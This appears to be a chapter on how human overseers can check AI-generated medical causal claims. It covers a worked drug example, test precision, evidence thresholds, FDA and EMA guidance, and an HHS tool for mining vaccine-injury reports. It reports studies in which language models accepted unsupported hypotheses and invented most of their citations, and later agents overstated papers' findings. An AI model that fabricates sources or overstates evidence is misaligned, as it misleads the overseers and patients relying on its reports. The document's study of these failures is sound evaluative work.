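At this point, one of the claim's premises is reasonably well supported, another is doubtful, and there is a known side effect. This is not enough to justify a trial, but it doesn't rule the claim out.

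### Checks that need new data

Independent data means data that neither the AI system nor the cited papers used. Before anyone looks at the data, the overseer should write down which analysis to run and which result would count as a failure. Otherwise it is easy to keep trying analyses until one supports the claim.

The charity pays for an analysis of health records. People who started tarvolin were 12% less likely to lose a large part of their kidney function than people who started a different asthma pill (risk ratio 0.88). But the negative controls, outcomes that the drug should not affect, had an average risk ratio of 0.93, so the corrected ratio is about 0.95. Mendelian randomization gives an odds ratio of 0.97 for people who inherit lower levels of protein M, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.05. Both results are compatible with a small benefit and with none.

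Researchers grow kidney tissue in a high-sugar solution and add tarvolin at the concentration found in patients' blood. They test 20 randomly chosen drugs in the same way, without knowing which is which. Tarvolin reduces scarring more than 18 of the 20 do. A drug with no special effect would rank in the top three of 21 about 14% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence for tarvolin.

The charity could reasonably stop here. Suppose it instead joins other funders to run a trial in 600 patients. After two years, protein M has fallen by 28% in the tarvolin group. Filtration has fallen by 3.2 units a year on tarvolin and 3.4 on placebo, a difference of 0.2 with a confidence interval of −0.4 to 0.8. Premise 1 was true, even at the ordinary dose, but there is no good evidence that the drug protects kidneys, and a large benefit is very unlikely. The trial doesn't show whether protein M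 was only a marker or higher blood pressure cancelled out a real benefit.

### What a second test adds

In the earlier screening example, a test accepted 80 true links and 495 false ones, so its precision was 14%. Suppose the overseer puts all 575 through a second test that is just as good and whose mistakes are independent of the first test's. The second test accepts 80% of the true links (64) and 5% of the false ones (about 25). Precision rises to 64 out of 89, or about 72%.

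Each test multiplies the odds by 16, so the odds of 16 to 99 after the first test become 256 to 99 after the second. A third independent test would raise precision to about 98%. But each test also rejects a fifth of the true links that reach it, so only 51 of the original 100 would remain after three tests.

How much the second test helps depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose both tests use health records, and some of the 495 false links passed the first test because of a confounder that is also present in the second set of records. Those links will pass again. If half of the 495 are like this, about 248 will pass because of the confounder, and about 12 of the rest will pass by chance.

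| Share of the 495 false links that pass again because of a shared error | False links left | True links left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 64 | 72% |
| 10% | 72 | 64 | 47% |
| 25% | 142 | 64 | 31% |
| 50% | 260 | 64 | 20% |
| 100% | 495 | 64 | 11% |

Even a 10% overlap removes nearly half of the improvement. In the last row, the second test makes the results worse because it discards 16 true links and no false ones.

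After an analysis of health records, an overseer will usually learn more from genetic data or an experiment than from another set of records. A second opinion from a language model may add very little if the model was trained on the same papers as the system that made the claim.

### Language models as checkers

Many overseers will be tempted to let a language model check a claim, because it can read the papers behind the claim and give a verdict in minutes. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this task. The 17 hypotheses came from an earlier study of people with diabetes who kept returning to the emergency room. One was that poor circulation in the leg veins causes chronic foot ulcers. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses supported and six not. Each model had to say whether published evidence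 supported the hypothesis and, if so, supply three papers with exact titles, links, abstracts and quotations.

The models accepted too many unsupported hypotheses. Their precision was between 0.69 and 0.79, compared with 0.65 for a program that accepted all 17 hypotheses. Five of the eight models reached 12 correct verdicts, one more than that program. Most accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, but the models rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones, a specificity of 0.17 to 0.50.

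Precision would be far lower in an open search, where few candidates are true. If 1% of 10,000 candidates are true, a checker that accepts every true link and half of the false ones would accept 100 true links and 4,950 false ones, a precision of 2%. If its specificity were 0.17, its precision would be 1.2%, barely above the 1% with no check.

The models' citations were less reliable than their verdicts. Of the 369 papers the eight models cited, 103 (28%) existed, and only 67 (18%) both existed and supported the hypothesis. Gemini Pro did best, with 28 real papers out of 48, while none of Mistral's 46 were real. A correct verdict did not indicate that a model's sources were sound. Llama-4-Maverick had the most correct verdicts, 14 out of 17, but only one of its 42 citations was a real paper that supported the hypothesis.

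The study was small, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge. Rejecting three of the six unsupported hypotheses gives a 95% confidence interval for specificity of 12% to 88%. The prompt was also leading, since it asked the model to imagine being a researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis". The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and half of them reported answering from memory without searching. A current model that opens the papers it cites should invent far fewer citations, but it may still overstate the papers' findings, as newer agents did in the SciConBench audit.

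A checker also needs to notice when none of the answers offered is right. In *HypothesisMed*, Manik and Wang (2026) took medical exam questions, removed the correct answer from some and duplicated it in others. Two small models then labeled each set of answers as valid, incomplete or contradictory, and were right 31% and 42% of the time. Always answering "contradictory" would have scored 50%, because half of the sets were contradictory. Larger models might do much better.

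#### Calibrating a checker

The overseer calibrates a checker by measuring how often it is right on cases with known answers before trusting it on new ones. An easy way to do this is to plant errors. The overseer could take 50 premises that a person has already verified and alter 25 of them, by reversing the direction of an effect or removing a dose. If the checker flags 22 of the altered premises and 5 of the others, it catches 88% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 20% of the sound premises.

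The record-keeping behind a check can go wrong. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) audits one company's system for checking synthetic notes about patients' care. The company's software had planted 69 errors in 47 notes. Human reviewers had finished 22 of those notes, where they confirmed 22 planted errors, rejected 9 and added 79 of their own. These counts give a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.22 under the standard formulas.

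Both numbers measure how well the planted errors matched the reviewers' opinions, not how well the model performed, because the records contained no output from the model. The scoring software also returned a perfect 1.0 when it had nothing to count. Chang and Zhu recommend separate records of what someone planted, what the model flagged, what reviewers decided about each flag, and what reviewers found on their own. They studied one private system, so the audit shows that this mistake can happen but not how common it is. An overseer who is told that a checker has "71% precision" can at least ask to see the list of its flags.

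Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. A model that catches every reversed sentence could still miss a confounder.

#### What models are good for

There is still a strong case for using models if they do the searching and a person makes the judgment. Models are fast. Kosmos, for example, reads about 1,500 papers in an average run, which takes at most 12 hours. Models can also search more widely, by trying every synonym for a drug and reading papers in languages the overseer doesn't know.

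Models are probably most useful for finding contrary papers. If a model rates a claim as well supported, the overseer has to repeat much of the work to check. If it produces a paper in which the drug made patients worse, the overseer can open the paper and confirm this within minutes. Ruling out a false alarm takes little time, and a correct warning can save years. The results from Ahmed and colleagues fit this use. For the models that accepted every supported hypothesis, each rejection was correct, although no model made more than three.

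In the tarvolin example, the overseer could ask a model to make the best case against the claim, with a source for every point. This model should be different from the one that proposed the link and should not see the original argument, so that it is less likely to repeat the same mistake. If it found no contrary papers, that would still be only weak evidence for the claim.

### How much evidence each action needs

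The charity needs less certainty to fund an experiment than a doctor needs to prescribe the drug. If an assay costs $20,000 and a true link would be worth $1 million to the charity, the assay is worth funding whenever the link has more than a 2% chance of being true. If the assay would detect only half of true links, the threshold is 4%. The 14% chance that a link is true after passing one good test is well above both thresholds.

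For a treatment, the overseer has to weigh the benefit if the link is true against the harm if it is false:

odds that the link is true > harm if false / benefit if true

If the benefit of acting on a true link is as large as the harm of acting on a false one, the link needs a better than even chance of being true. If the harm is four times as large, it needs more than an 80% chance, so the 72% that remains after two independent tests is not enough. These calculations leave out a lot, such as side effects that occur even when the drug works, but they show why different decisions need different standards.

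| Action | What is lost if the link is false | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Fund an assay | Money and a few months | Desk checks that find no fatal flaw |
| Start a small trial | More money, and some risk to volunteers | A result from independent data or a laboratory, with a fair comparison, and a dose known to be safe |
| Treat one patient who has no other options | Side effects and perhaps the patient's remaining time | Known safety, a specialist's review, consent, and a record of the outcome whatever it is |
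| Treat patients routinely | Harm to many people, who may also miss a better treatment | Randomized trials that measure what matters to patients |
| Change a guideline or national policy | Harm on a large scale, and public trust | Several such trials or, for rare harms, comparisons in large and separate populations |
| Pause a product that may be harmful | People go without it for a while | A strong warning sign, with a proper study already under way |

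The minimums are a judgment, and an overseer might set them higher or lower. Whether an action can be reversed matters as much as its size, since a pause can end after a few months but a patient can't undo a stroke.

The desk checks on the tarvolin claim justified analyzing the records. The results were too weak to justify giving the drug to anyone outside a trial, although doctors could already prescribe it for asthma.

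### The positions of the FDA and EMA

The main US document is the Food and Drug Administration's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that produces information about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. It explicitly excludes AI in drug discovery, so it doesn't apply to a system that only proposes that an asthma drug might help the kidneys. A company would still have to show through the usual studies that the drug works. The draft would apply if the company used AI to analyze patient records and submitted the results as evidence.

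For such uses, the FDA recommends seven steps: define the question, define what the model will be used for, assess the risk, plan how to show that the model is credible, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate. According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the risk depends on how much the model contributes compared with other evidence and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. An AI analysis that supports two large trials would therefore need less scrutiny than one that is the only evidence of safety.

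The draft has no legal force, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in mid-2026. The same page reports that the agency's drug center handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. According to RAPS's *DIA*, FDA officials said at a June 2026 conference that more companies were submitting work that combines AI with real-world evidence, which includes health records. It is unclear when the final version will appear. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

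In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and FDA issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists the first four as human-centered design, a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards, and a clear context of use. The principles are high-level, and McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that they are not formal guidance. Work has begun on a more detailed EU guideline, according to an announcement carried by TMF, a German medical research association. It builds on a paper that EMA published in 2024.

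An overseer looking for the latest US documents should also search for "Super Intelligence", the term FDA (2026) now uses for AI under a presidential order.

### The US tool for vaccine injury reports

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing an AI tool that raises many of these issues. It would search the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a database that the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have run since 1990 to catch safety problems after vaccines are approved. Anyone can submit a report, and nobody has to verify it.

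The project's stated purpose grew between the department's 2024 and 2025 lists of AI projects. In the 2024 list, HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses* describes a language model that would answer reviewers' one-off queries about the database. FDA began the work in December 2023, and the entry rates it as affecting neither rights nor safety. The 2025 list describes a generative AI tool that finds patterns in the reports and generates hypotheses about the negative effects of vaccines, according to Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, first published by *Wired*.

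The tool uses unverified reports rather than studies, so its hypotheses are based on weaker evidence than the links in literature-based discovery. A published premise usually comes from a comparison between groups, while a VAERS report records only that a person became ill at some point after a vaccination. VAERS also doesn't record how many people received each vaccine, so a large number of reports may only mean that many people received that vaccine.

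An invented example shows how many reports coincidence can produce. Suppose 10 million people receive a harmless vaccine, and in any six-week period one person in 10,000 develops a certain nerve disorder. About 1,000 of those vaccinated will develop it within six weeks anyway. If 5% of these cases are reported, VAERS will receive about 50 reports of the disorder soon after vaccination. A language model could easily find this pattern and papers that suggest a mechanism for it.

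Critics worry about the output and about who will use it. Paul Offit, a pediatrician and former CDC adviser, told *Wired* that VAERS is noisy and has no control group. Jesse Goodman, a professor of medicine at Georgetown University, expects many false alerts, which skilled people will need to follow up at a time when CDC has lost many staff. Some experts fear that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime vaccine critic, will use the hypotheses to support policies he already favors. Citeline's *AI and Adverse Events* reports that FDA officials have said deciding whether a product caused an adverse event still requires human judgment.

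There is also a good argument for the tool. Goodman thinks language models could detect safety problems nobody has noticed. VAERS has helped reveal real problems, including a rare clotting disorder after Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine and heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines, mainly in young men.

The first rotavirus vaccine shows how officials can act on unverified reports without treating them as proof. Jake Scott, a doctor, describes the case in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article published by CIDRAP. In July 1999, CDC published 15 VAERS reports of infants who had developed a blocked bowel after receiving the vaccine. It said the evidence suggested a causal link but did not establish one, and recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. The vaccine was withdrawn only after studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated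 infants confirmed the risk.

HHS had not deployed the hypothesis tool by early 2026, when the second list came out. Since then the government has changed how it collects and displays the reports, and a new FDA platform publishes VAERS data in real time beside reports on drugs and other products. FDA acknowledges that such reports "have limitations", but CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* says it is unclear how anyone will assess their credibility.

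In October 2026, HHS (2026) announced a further package on vaccine injuries. According to Scott, it consists of a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination, a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries, a requirement that electronic health records capture such events, and an easier way to file reports by phone. The package does not include the AI tool. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that some medical organizations have questioned how the public may perceive these efforts.

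Easier reporting could help officials notice a real problem sooner. But Scott argues that the payments and the clinic will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise. If payments doubled the share of cases reported from 5% to 10%, the harmless vaccine in the example would generate 100 reports instead of 50. A tool looking for rising numbers would flag the vaccine, and only a comparison with unvaccinated people would show that actual injuries had not increased.
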